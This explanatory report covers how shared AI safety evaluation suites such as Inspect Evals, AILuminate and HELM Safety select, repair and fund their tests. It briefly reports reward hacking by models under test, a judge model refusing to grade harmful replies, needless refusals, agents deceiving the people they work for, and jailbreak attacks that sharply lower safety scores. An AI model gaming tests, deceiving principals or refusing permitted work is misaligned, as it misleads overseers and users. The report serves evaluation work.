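# How shared AI safety evaluation suites are selected, maintained and funded

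## What shared safety evaluation suites are and who runs them

A shared AI safety evaluation suite is a collection of tests that many organisations use to find out whether AI systems give harmful answers, have dangerous abilities or lack working safeguards. AI developers, government institutes, universities and specialised testing firms all use these suites. Because they run the same questions under the same scoring rules, they can compare one company's system with another's, or a new version with an old one. Somebody has to choose the tests, keep the software working, replace tests that have become too easy and pay for the work, and often that is someone who neither wrote the tests nor relies on the results.

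Shared suites exist largely because safety tests used to be scattered. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cited a survey that counted 102 new safety benchmarks since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire described how organisations wasted effort by each writing their own version of the same test, with no outside review.

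### A simple test and its vocabulary

SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 short requests that a chatbot should refuse, such as "How can I make a bomb?" Its creators read the replies of 15 models themselves and published the percentage that were unsafe. HELM Safety, a Stanford University suite that includes the test, automates this step. In the version that Kaiyom and colleagues launched, two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest, and the score is the average of their ratings.

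An evaluation, or test, is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that someone runs on an AI system to measure one property. Here the property is refusal of plainly dangerous requests, and the system is the chatbot. An evaluation becomes a benchmark when many people use it to compare systems. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition that requires a community of researchers to have taken up the dataset and its metric as a shared way of comparing methods.

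A suite is a collection of evaluations that someone has chosen and published together. HELM Safety, for example, combines SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest and three others. The combination helps because a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests but do badly on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound violent, such as how to "kill" a Docker process (stop a running program).

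A framework is the software that sends the prompts, collects the replies, applies the scoring rule and records the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes a framework called Inspect, which is easily confused with Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run on it. For new tests, Inspect Evals has recently become a register, which is a list that points to evaluations whose code stays with their authors.

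Tests also become less reliable over time. The 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests are public, so they can end up in a new model's training data, which is called contamination. A contaminated model may refuse those exact requests but answer them when they are reworded, in which case its score overstates its safety. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing tools, said that models overfit to tests that circulate widely.

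The usual defence is a holdout set, meaning test items or answers that the operator withholds from developers. MLCommons, which runs the industry benchmark AILuminate, publishes 12,000 practice prompts in each language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that leading systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. Kaiyom and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024 in the scores of the top models they tested. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* entry, which draws on HELM Safety results for 81 models, now marks the test as saturated. The test can still expose a model that fails to refuse the most obviously harmful requests, but it is of little use for ranking the best models.

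### Four kinds of suite

The government institute AISI, the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute started Inspect Evals, an open-source repository of AI evaluations, in 2024. It held more than 70 evaluations when *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) described its first months of upkeep, and more than 120 by May 2026. They cover cybersecurity, safeguards, scheming, bias and general abilities such as coding and mathematics. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the repository and released *inspect-evals 0.30.0* on 23 November 2026.

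AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium and US nonprofit funded by sponsors and member companies. It covers 12 categories of hazard and grades each system against a reference system. A grade of "Good", for example, means that the system gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many rule-breaking replies as the reference. The benchmark is active, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 109 models benchmarked and current work on tests for AI agents. The same page lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff have taken part in the working group, so developers help to write a test of their own products.

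Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched the HELM Safety leaderboard in November 2024 with five tests and 24 models. Under CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM, the framework it runs on, as their time allows since 1 June 2026. The leaderboards stay online, but CRFM will add no new evaluations to them.

The AI security firm Gray Swan, based in Pittsburgh, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA (Gray Swan, 2026). Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. It also does private work for companies it ranks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera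 ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. The tracker is days old, so it has no record of upkeep yet.

### The life of a test

Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, and identified five stages in a benchmark's life: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. These stages roughly reflect the perspective of a test's author. Once a test joins a shared suite, other people also make decisions about it, and different parties pay for it.

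A test is usually proposed by its author, whose employer or funder has paid for the writing, but a client can also ask for a test on a given subject. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses, under a research agreement with the US government's AI testing centre. (The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, until 2026, when it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Fenkell told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry.

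Whoever operates a suite decides which tests to include and bears the cost of reviewing them. The HELM Safety team surveyed the published tests and picked five that together covered six kinds of risk. Inspect Evals used to put every submission through a long quality review before accepting its code. Since May 2026, new entries in its register have had to pass a shorter set of checks, such as whether the code exists, can run and matches its description. Its maintainers can waive some of these checks.

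Each test run costs money because commercial developers charge for the use of their models. The operator of a public leaderboard decides which systems to test and pays for the runs, as Stanford did for the 24 models it tested. Anybody can use open-source code like Inspect Evals to test any model through their own account. AILuminate's official grades rely on private prompts, so a developer that wants a grade has to apply to MLCommons.

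Repair means fixing a test that no longer works as intended. At Inspect Evals, users who find a fault send in records of the failed run, and a small group of approved contributors writes the fix. Users get this work free, which makes it hard to finance. When the charity Arcadia Impact ran the project, its *Inspect Evals* appeal asked donors for $50,000 just to keep operations going while the charity looked for other funders.

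Revision changes the test itself, for example by removing bad prompts or adding harder ones, so scores from before and after may not be comparable. Reuel and colleagues therefore recommend a clear version label for small changes and a new release for large ones. In a register, authors revise their own code at their own expense, but the entry keeps pointing to a fixed earlier version until someone submits an update and a reviewer accepts it.

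Retirement is the decision to stop running, reporting or supporting a test. Reuel and colleagues ask authors who no longer maintain a benchmark to say so in its official materials. Writing a notice takes almost no effort, but someone must still be on the project to do it. HELM's notice is a good example because it gives a date, sets out what will and will not continue, and suggests that users look at other frameworks.

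### Who relies on the results

Developers use suites to find weaknesses before a release and to support their safety claims afterwards. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers private tests with findings rigorous enough to cite in a model card, the document that describes a model and its risks. Arcadia Impact names AISI, CAISI, METR and RAND among the users of Inspect Evals. METR and RAND are American research organisations that study AI risks.

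A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers gets no protection from filters on the developer's servers. Kolter argued in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that such a company will want to know whether the model behaves reasonably by default.

Regulators are starting to depend on benchmarks too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites several passages in the European Union's AI Act. The most important is Article 51, under which benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk and so carry extra duties. Most of the review, which covers about 100 critical studies, warns that benchmarks do not yet deserve that much trust.

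Outside raters also use the suites' scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) compares eight AI companies by their scores on AIR-Bench, another safety leaderboard on HELM. The scores range from 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 and come from an October 2025 release. Under the maintenance policy, newer models will not appear on the leaderboard.

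### How a neglected test misleads

Some faults in a test are obvious. The dataset for MATH, a well-known capability test of mathematics, became unavailable after a copyright complaint, according to the Inspect Evals catalogue, so anyone who tries to download the questions gets nothing. It is worse when a test still produces a score that no longer means what users think it means.

A judge model that refuses to grade harmful replies can make a chatbot look safer than it is. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge for SimpleSafetyTests, it often refused to grade harmful text, and it graded only 73% of one especially bad set of replies. Suppose a chatbot refuses 80 of 100 requests and answers 20, so its score should be 0.80. If the judge declines to grade half of the harmful answers and the software drops ungraded items, the score becomes 80 out of 90, or 0.89.

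The Stanford team noticed the problem and chose judges that rarely failed. But those judges are products that other companies can withdraw or alter, and Stanford CRFM warns that HELM's tests may break for this sort of reason now that nobody actively supports them. It advises users to check a test before using it. Without a maintainer to do this once for everyone, each user has to do it alone, and a buyer who only reads the leaderboard probably won't.

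Tests that share a name can also differ. HarmBench, another of the five tests in HELM Safety, originally wrapped each harmful request in one of 16 attack methods, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. HELM Safety sends the requests directly and uses a different judge, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry. When Kaiyom and colleagues added a single automated attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 0.633 to 0.281, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 0.981 to 0.879. Someone who compares one model's HELM score with another's original HarmBench score is using results from two different tests, and may not find out unless a maintainer has kept the documentation up to date.

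## How tests are chosen for a suite

A suite's score reflects only the hazards its tests cover, so whoever picks the tests also decides which hazards the score leaves out. The maintainers of Inspect Evals use a checklist to choose tests. AILuminate's working group agreed on a list of hazards by consensus, and a small Stanford team picked HELM Safety's tests itself.

### A maintainer's checklist

The maintainers of Inspect Evals find candidates in technical reports, in a newsletter called The AI Evaluation Substack and in suggestions from users. As Abbas and colleagues described the process in 2025, they put the candidates on a roadmap, score how hard each would be to implement and note which abilities it covers. They then set priorities, partly by looking for the areas where the collection has the fewest tests. A candidate also moves up the list if it

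- is well established and other researchers cite it;
- comes from a major AI laboratory or an academic group;
- is hard for the leading models and separates them from one another;
- sets a task to carry out, not just a question to answer;
- has a clear scope and a method that others can verify;
- has earlier results to compare with.

Abbas and colleagues present these as some of their criteria and give no weights, although the criteria conflict. SimpleSafetyTests, for example, has a clear scope and plenty of earlier results, but the best models all pass it and its requests are simple. Citations take years to build up, so counting them favours older tests, which have had longer to enter models' training data. Citations also do not show that a test works. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of tests for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks), notes that several of the most-cited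 benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent audits.

The preference for tests from major laboratories and academic groups saves time for a team that cannot vet every author. It also lets AI developers get tests into the suite more easily than unknown researchers can, because a developer's tests count as credibly sourced.

To get the tests on the roadmap built, Abbas and colleagues posted public requests for the ones they most wanted and organised volunteers into groups of five to ten engineers, each under one project manager. The groups spent five weeks moving published tests into the collection. This arrangement probably favours tests that an engineer can finish in that time. Agent tests are awkward to add because they often have few tasks, and the tasks vary a lot. If an agent completes none of them, a contributor has to read the logs to find out whether the agent or the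 test is at fault. Tests with private questions are also awkward because there is no standard way to get access to the questions.

Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection could become a monoculture that misses important abilities. Their rule of filling gaps helps only with gaps that the maintainers can see from their own categories. The nine categories in 2025 were agents, assistants, coding, cybersecurity, knowledge, mathematics, multimodal tests (which use images or sound as well as text), reasoning and safeguards. Bias and scheming had no categories of their own, though the collection now covers both. The roadmap has probably had less influence over new entries since the register opened in May 2026, because authors decide for themselves whether to submit.

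### Consensus in a working group

AILuminate's operators buy new questions instead of collecting published tests, so their main choice is which hazards to ask about. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group that anyone could join, although most members were researchers and engineers. Volunteers led its eight workstreams, and the group settled design questions, including the list of hazards, by consensus. Contractors for MLCommons made most of the business and infrastructure decisions.

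The list took more than one attempt. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) set out 13 categories of hazard but had tests for only seven of them, with 43,090 prompts that its creators generated from templates. After feedback on that draft, the group settled on 12 categories for version 1.0:

- **Physical hazards:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
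- **Nonphysical hazards:** nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
- **Contextual hazards:** sexual content and specialised advice (on elections, money, health or law).

For each category, the group wrote down what a chatbot may and may not say. A reply may describe a violent crime, for example, but must not enable, encourage or endorse one. MLCommons then looked for suppliers to write the prompts. It heard from more than 25 organisations, invited six to submit full proposals and chose three. It asked for the same number of prompts on every hazard.

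Ghosh and colleagues wanted industry, academia and civil society to adopt the list, and they say it had to be simple for all three to accept it. They describe the physical and nonphysical hazards as a minimum and expect some companies to be stricter. The contextual hazards look like a way of handling disagreement. The standard lets users leave out contextual categories that do not apply to them, since one company may want its product to write erotica while another sells to schools.

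The rule for specialised advice shows how the need for agreement can weaken a test. Under the guidance, evaluators check for a disclaimer or a refusal and must not judge whether the advice is accurate. A chatbot can therefore pass with dangerously wrong medical advice as long as it suggests seeing a doctor. A group of engineers could hardly have agreed on what counts as correct advice in medicine, law and finance, and checking for it would have cost far more.

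Tests chosen by consensus tend to cover hazards that nearly everyone already condemns. Version 1.0 has a category for hate but none for bias, which Ghosh and colleagues list under exploratory work. It also applies the same rules in every country. Other omissions probably have more to do with cost. Each test sends one message and grades one reply, so the benchmark misses harm that builds up over a long conversation, and its prompts do not imitate expert attackers.

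Developers took part directly in these decisions. The AILuminate paper lists staff of NVIDIA, Meta and Google DeepMind among its main authors, and one of the three chairs worked at Google. Under a consensus rule, a company can delay a decision on a proposed hazard by continuing to object, without having to win a vote.

### Curation by a research team

To build HELM Safety, Kaiyom and colleagues at Stanford started with six kinds of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They took these from earlier research that sorted the rules in AI developers' acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. They then went through a survey of safety benchmarks by Röttger and colleagues, did their own search, and picked five tests, giving a reason for each.

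| Test | Contents | Why the team chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social groups | To measure discrimination |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 plainly harmful requests | To set a minimum that any model should meet |
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests | To measure how well jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) work |
| Anthropic Red Team | 38,961 attacks from conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies | To see what human and automated attackers can bring out |
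| XSTest | 450 safe and unsafe requests | To check borderline cases and needless refusals |

A small team can choose tests quickly and explain each choice, and readers can then check the explanation against the result. The explanation for HarmBench does not match the result, because the team chose it to measure jailbreaks but the leaderboard leaves out the jailbreak attacks. Readers of the main ranking therefore cannot see how much those attacks lower a model's score.

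Basing the suite on developers' policies also limits what it can cover. Those policies deal with misuse by customers, so they have no obvious category for harm that a model causes on its own initiative, such as an agent deceiving the person it works for.

Curators also tend to pick tests from a small circle of researchers. Röttger, who led the survey, also led XSTest. AILuminate's main authors include him and the researchers who led BBQ and SimpleSafetyTests, and Percy Liang of the HELM Safety team was one of its chairs. These people know the field well, and the overlap is not improper. But if a model does well on both HELM Safety and AILuminate, the second result is weaker confirmation than it would be from a separate group.

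The Stanford team never changed its selection much. A file list from Stanford NLP (2025) shows the same five tests in the May 2025 release, and they remained in the October release. By then four of them hardly separated the leading models. In scores collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), six models from different companies all got at least 0.92 on every test except HarmBench, where they ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. HELM Safety weights the five tests equally, and HarmBench accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5's average of 0.98 and Grok 4's average of 0.84. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* entry now marks HarmBench as saturated, like SimpleSafetyTests.

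### What the field's tests cover

Suites built from published tests depend on what researchers have written, which depends in turn on what funders ask for. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks to find out what they measure. They searched the main machine learning, language and AI ethics conferences, plus preprints, for papers that mention benchmarks together with words such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They read the abstracts to remove irrelevant papers, then classified the rest in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure. One author classified each benchmark and another checked the result.

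The review sorts benchmarks by how well people understood the risk beforehand:

- 170 test for known problems with fixed triggers, such as a set list of jailbreak prompts.
- 33 search for new forms of a known problem, for example by automatically varying the attacks.
- Five deal with problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but rarely treat as safety issues, such as models that fail on unfamiliar data.
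- Two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

Most of the tests also have a similar format. Yu and colleagues found that 89% use a fixed set of questions, 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates and 68% examine a single exchange with the model. Only 34% are explicit about which risks they cover. The team stopped collecting tests once the sample seemed repetitive, so these percentages are not exact figures for the whole field. The sample also leaves out tests that companies and governments never published, but an imbalance of 170 to two is too large for sampling to explain.

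Suites use fixed questions largely because they are cheap to run. A computer can send a question, read one reply and record a pass or a fail thousands of times without supervision. Ghosh and colleagues chose automatic grading for AILuminate because human grading does not scale, and Kaiyom and colleagues gave a similar reason. The checklist gives maintainers a reason to choose tasks over questions, but they can only choose from existing tests.

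Even when a suite has good coverage, its designers must decide how much each hazard should count. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. For Claude 3 Haiku, they give a refusal rate of 97.8% on self-harm, which makes up 0.05% of real conversations, and 84.8% on sexual content, which makes up 5.93%. The formula gives about 11 harmful answers on self-harm and about 9,000 on sexual content per million requests of all kinds. (Yu and colleagues print about 1,200 for sexual content, which does not follow from their formula.) A suite with the same number of prompts for every hazard does not show this difference. Severity matters as well as frequency, since one useful answer about a biological weapon could do more damage than thousands of obscene stories. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between degrees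 of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

### Checking whether a safety score tracks capability

A test can add nothing to a suite even if it covers an important subject. For example, if a test of "ethics" mainly measures how well a model understands difficult text, larger models will score better, and their developers can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) warns against this practice, which gives the paper its title, and proposes a way to detect tests that make it possible.

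The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured 71% of the variation between the models, and the researchers used each model's value on it as its capability score.

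Next, they ran the same models on a safety test, arranged the scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. Spearman's method compares only the order of the models. With *n* models and no ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here is an invented example with five models and three safety tests.

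| Model | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Jailbreak resistance | Basic refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 90 | 40 | 97.4 |
| B | 2 | 84 | 85 | 97.3 |
| C | 1 | 86 | 55 | 97.2 |
| D | −2 | 70 | 60 | 97.1 |
| E | −5 | 61 | 50 | 97.0 |
| **Correlation with capability** | | **90%** | **−10%** | **100%** |

The ethics quiz puts the models in the same order as the capability ranking, except that B and C swap places. Each moves by one rank, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On jailbreak resistance, the most capable model comes last, Σ*d*² is 22 and the correlation is −10%. The jailbreak test therefore provides information that the capability ranking doesn't, while the quiz adds little.

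Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
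| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Correct answers when the text settles the matter | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to attack | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoidance of stereotypes when the text does not settle the matter | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
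| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

BBQ includes clear questions as a comparison for its ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues found developers, including Google DeepMind, reporting scores on the clear half as a safety result. HELM Safety's main figure for BBQ is plain accuracy, so a higher score may partly reflect better reading comprehension.

Ren and colleagues asked creators of new safety tests to publish this correlation and to look for properties that do not improve automatically with scale. They blamed safetywashing partly on public relations and partly on researchers who describe capability work as safety work to please grantmakers.

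### Why a correlated test may be worth keeping

Correlation doesn't measure how much scores differ between models. In the invented example, the basic refusals test has a perfect correlation with capability, yet the best model beats the worst by only 0.4 points. A reader raised this objection in the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper, and suggested measuring how much a score rises with capability. A co-author replied that the paper used correlations mainly to have a standard measure across benchmarks. He agreed that a test whose scores barely vary is harder to misuse, even if its correlation is high.

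The purpose of a test also matters. Ren and colleagues wanted to know who deserves credit for progress on safety, but a hospital choosing a chatbot wants to know how often it states falsehoods, regardless of whether the improvement came from safety research or a larger training run. A correlation is also only a tendency across models, so a truthfulness test can still reveal the one capable model that makes things up, which would go unnoticed if the suite had dropped the test.

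Some tests are valuable because they track capability. WMDP has one of the strongest correlations with capability in Ren and colleagues' study. The correlation is negative because more capable models know more about dangerous subjects, and Ren and colleagues did not consider the test prone to safetywashing. A suite that rejected every test strongly correlated with capability, in either direction, would exclude WMDP and miss this increase in dangerous knowledge.

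Often the problem is how a test is labeled. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a correlation of 77.7%, but its creators promoted it partly as a tool for research on supervising AI. Inspect Evals includes it as a test of scientific knowledge, which is a fair description.

Ren and colleagues pointed out that a low correlation does not make a test good. Random scores would also have a correlation close to zero. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a related fault in R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models they tested, although all five can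 tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

The same study shows how unstable these correlations can be. Wang and colleagues ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and used two knowledge tests to measure capability. The ability to recognise safe records in R-Judge correlated at 0.85 with one of the knowledge tests across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models and disappeared across 18. Results from a few models are therefore a risky basis for admitting or rejecting a test. Ren and colleagues' figures come from a larger group, but those models are now more than two years old.

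Wang and colleagues also tried a more useful method than a simple cut-off. They removed the part of each safety score that general knowledge could explain, then checked whether the rest still predicted behaviour on other tests. For AgentHarm, the rest correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models, although some agreement was likely because both tests measure willingness to help with harm. None of the three safety tests that most models completed clearly predicted success at ordinary tasks, but the sample was too small to rule out a real link. *Beyond the Leaderboard* likewise concludes that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated.

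AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks capability. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared. It also recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe, the lowest figure in the group. It may have refused the harmful tasks or been too weak to finish them. Reporting refusals separately would help maintainers who include AgentHarm distinguish between these explanations.

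### Scoring the quality of a benchmark

BetterBench assesses quality more broadly, using 46 criteria that Reuel and colleagues drew up for the design, implementation, documentation and maintenance of a benchmark. The criteria include whether domain experts helped to design it, whether its code works and whether users have somewhere to report faults. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning the issue without dealing with it and 0 for ignoring it. At least two reviewers scored each benchmark independently and then had to agree. An average of 10 or more in a category counts as reasonably good.

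The team applied this to 24 benchmarks, most of them capability tests. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 points for design but only 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen had no easy way to reproduce their published results, and 14 had no published estimate of how much of a difference between scores might be due to chance. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, scored lowest at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0.

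These scores mainly measure whether a benchmark follows good practice. All criteria have equal weight, so comments in the code count as much as the involvement of experts. Reuel and colleagues also left out the hardest question, whether a benchmark measures what it claims to, because experts in each subject would have to answer it. A well-documented benchmark could therefore score highly even if it measures the wrong thing.

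There is no sign that Inspect Evals, AILuminate or HELM Safety admits tests on the basis of a BetterBench score, or that any of them requires a capability correlation. Reuel and colleagues criticised the UK government's Inspect for offering MMLU and GPQA side by side despite the gap in quality. A minimum BetterBench score of 10 would have kept GPQA and excluded MMLU, even though MMLU easily meets the Inspect Evals preference for well-cited tests with many earlier results.

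## How the code and scoring of tests are kept working

A suite that adopts a published test usually gets a paper, a dataset and the researchers' code, and the code tends to need the most work. Arcadia Impact, which used to maintain Inspect Evals, called research code notoriously low in quality. Researchers write it to produce one paper's results and gain little from testing it thoroughly. Other people then use it to examine models before release, when a bug can matter a great deal.

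### From research code to a usable test

Abbas and colleagues reported in 2025 that a volunteer moving a test into Inspect Evals first wrote a plan covering which parts of the test to include, how to score it and how to check the result. A project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before any coding began. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* suggests questions for this stage, such as what score a program would get by guessing or by leaving every answer blank. It also asks contributors to keep a dated log of design decisions, because papers leave out details that contributors then have to settle.

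The volunteer then wrote the code and unit tests, which are automatic checks that one part of a program gives the right output for a known input. A unit test for a scorer might give it the reply "The answer is B" and confirm that it awards a point when B is correct. The project required unit tests for every custom scorer and tool, and a check that the dataset still downloads. Volunteers worked in pairs and ran each other's versions on part of the data.

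Reviewers also read the logs of what the model received, wrote and did, because unit tests can't show whether it had a fair chance at a task. They looked for evidence that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. If a task depends on a missing file, for example, every model scores zero and the task just looks difficult. Reviewers also looked for reward hacking, in which a model gains points through a loophole without doing the task.

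The last step was to run leading models and compare their scores with the published ones. A gap of more than 5% required investigation. Abbas and colleagues found that such gaps were fairly common because authors often leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, or the exact version of the service they used. Without these details, a contributor can't easily tell whether a gap comes from an error in the new code or from running the model differently.

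By April 2026, AI agents could do much of this work. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required contributors to submit a review of the code, a report on whether the test measured what its name implied, and an analysis of the logs for each model. A human maintainer then read the code before accepting it. In Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for coding agents, the maintainers describe automatic scanners that sort the logs by cause. The scanners look for

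- failures caused by network faults, missing software or other outside problems;
- correct answers that lost points because of their format;
- refusals on ethical grounds;
- successes achieved through reward hacking.

The contributor decides which of these findings invalidate a result. The maintainers acknowledge that scanners, though faster than human readers, may miss subtler problems.

If a test uses a judge model, the judge's scores also need to be checked against human ratings. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends starting with 50 to 100 human ratings when the scores are used to compare systems. Ordinary error bars cover only sampling noise, so they don't show whether a judge is consistently too lenient.

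### How much a small check can miss

Contributors were supposed to run the whole dataset when they could afford to. Abbas and colleagues reported that contributors often ran only a random subset, limited to $100 in cost or 10–20% of the data.

Suppose a paper reports that a model answers 50% of the questions correctly, and a contributor runs the same model on 100 random questions. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is

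√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 10 points. Perfectly good code could therefore produce a score of 41% or 59%. To narrow the interval to 5 points, the contributor needs 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² questions, or about 385.

The table shows how often a contributor's score would meet the project's rule in this example. It assumes that the rule means within 5 percentage points of the published score and that the published 50% is exact.

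| Questions checked | 95% interval | Correct code passes | Code that lowers the true score to 40% passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | ±22 points | 50% | 35% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 73% | 18% |
| 385 | ±5 points | 95% | 2% |

With 100 questions, more than a quarter of correct versions would trigger an investigation, and almost a fifth of versions with a 10-point error would pass. An error of exactly 5 points is harder to catch because it puts the true score at the edge of the tolerance. It would pass about half the time with either 100 or 385 questions, so the maintainers would need a stricter tolerance as well as more data to catch it reliably.

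The later rules allowed even smaller checks. Under the *AGENTS.md* instructions, a contributor runs the full dataset or spends $5 per model, whichever is cheaper, and the agent warns that the budget is too small if it covers fewer than 20 items. A contributor can use a 20-item run to check that the code works and catch a gross error, but a run that small is nearly useless for confirming a published score.

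Repeating the same questions helps less than adding new ones. To decide when to stop repeating, Abbas and colleagues run 100 random questions ten times each, then measure the variance between repeats of the same question and the variance between the questions' average results. Repeating is worthwhile until the first variance, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the second. If the variances were 0.10 and 0.15, five repeats would reduce the first to 0.02. But the 95% interval on 100 questions would shrink only from about ±10 points to ±8, and the test would need five times as many runs.

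Comparing results question by question, as Abbas and colleagues do for two models, is a cheaper improvement. If the old and new code give different results on 10 of 100 questions, five in each direction, the 95% interval for the difference in their scores is about 6 points either way. The contributor can make this comparison only if the original authors have published their results for each question.

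AISI has also released a tool called optstop, which stops an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool cut 57–97% of the planned runs on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA without affecting the score estimates. AISI acknowledges that the reduction depends on how many runs were originally planned. The tool can't help a check whose entire budget is too small.

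### What breaks later

A test that passes every check can stop working a few months later, even if nobody changes its code, because it relies on software, data and models that other people control.

Changes to software libraries are a common cause of broken tests. Arcadia Impact reported that some evaluations stopped working when software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, moved to version 4.0.0. It also warned that a library change can alter how a test behaves without anyone noticing.

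*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined this problem in the code of 27 safety benchmarks. Twenty-one of them use OpenAI's Python library, which replaced its old commands in version 1.0.0. That change caused faults in six of them. Four use the old commands without specifying a library version that supports them, and two mix old and new commands, so no single version works. Two evaluators on the study repaired the code separately. One rewrote the commands using OpenAI's migration guide, while the other added code that made the old commands work or altered the library itself. Both got the tests to run, but their changes were undocumented, which makes their results harder to compare. The maintainers of a shared suite can avoid this by making one repair, recording it and giving it to everyone.

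The model under test can change too, even if its name stays the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK and US governments, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that a provider may run a compressed version of a model or format its prompts incorrectly. It advises testers to try a few items first and compare the results with the developer's reported scores. This catches large faults, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the tester made a mistake, because the developer may have used settings that raise its model's scores.

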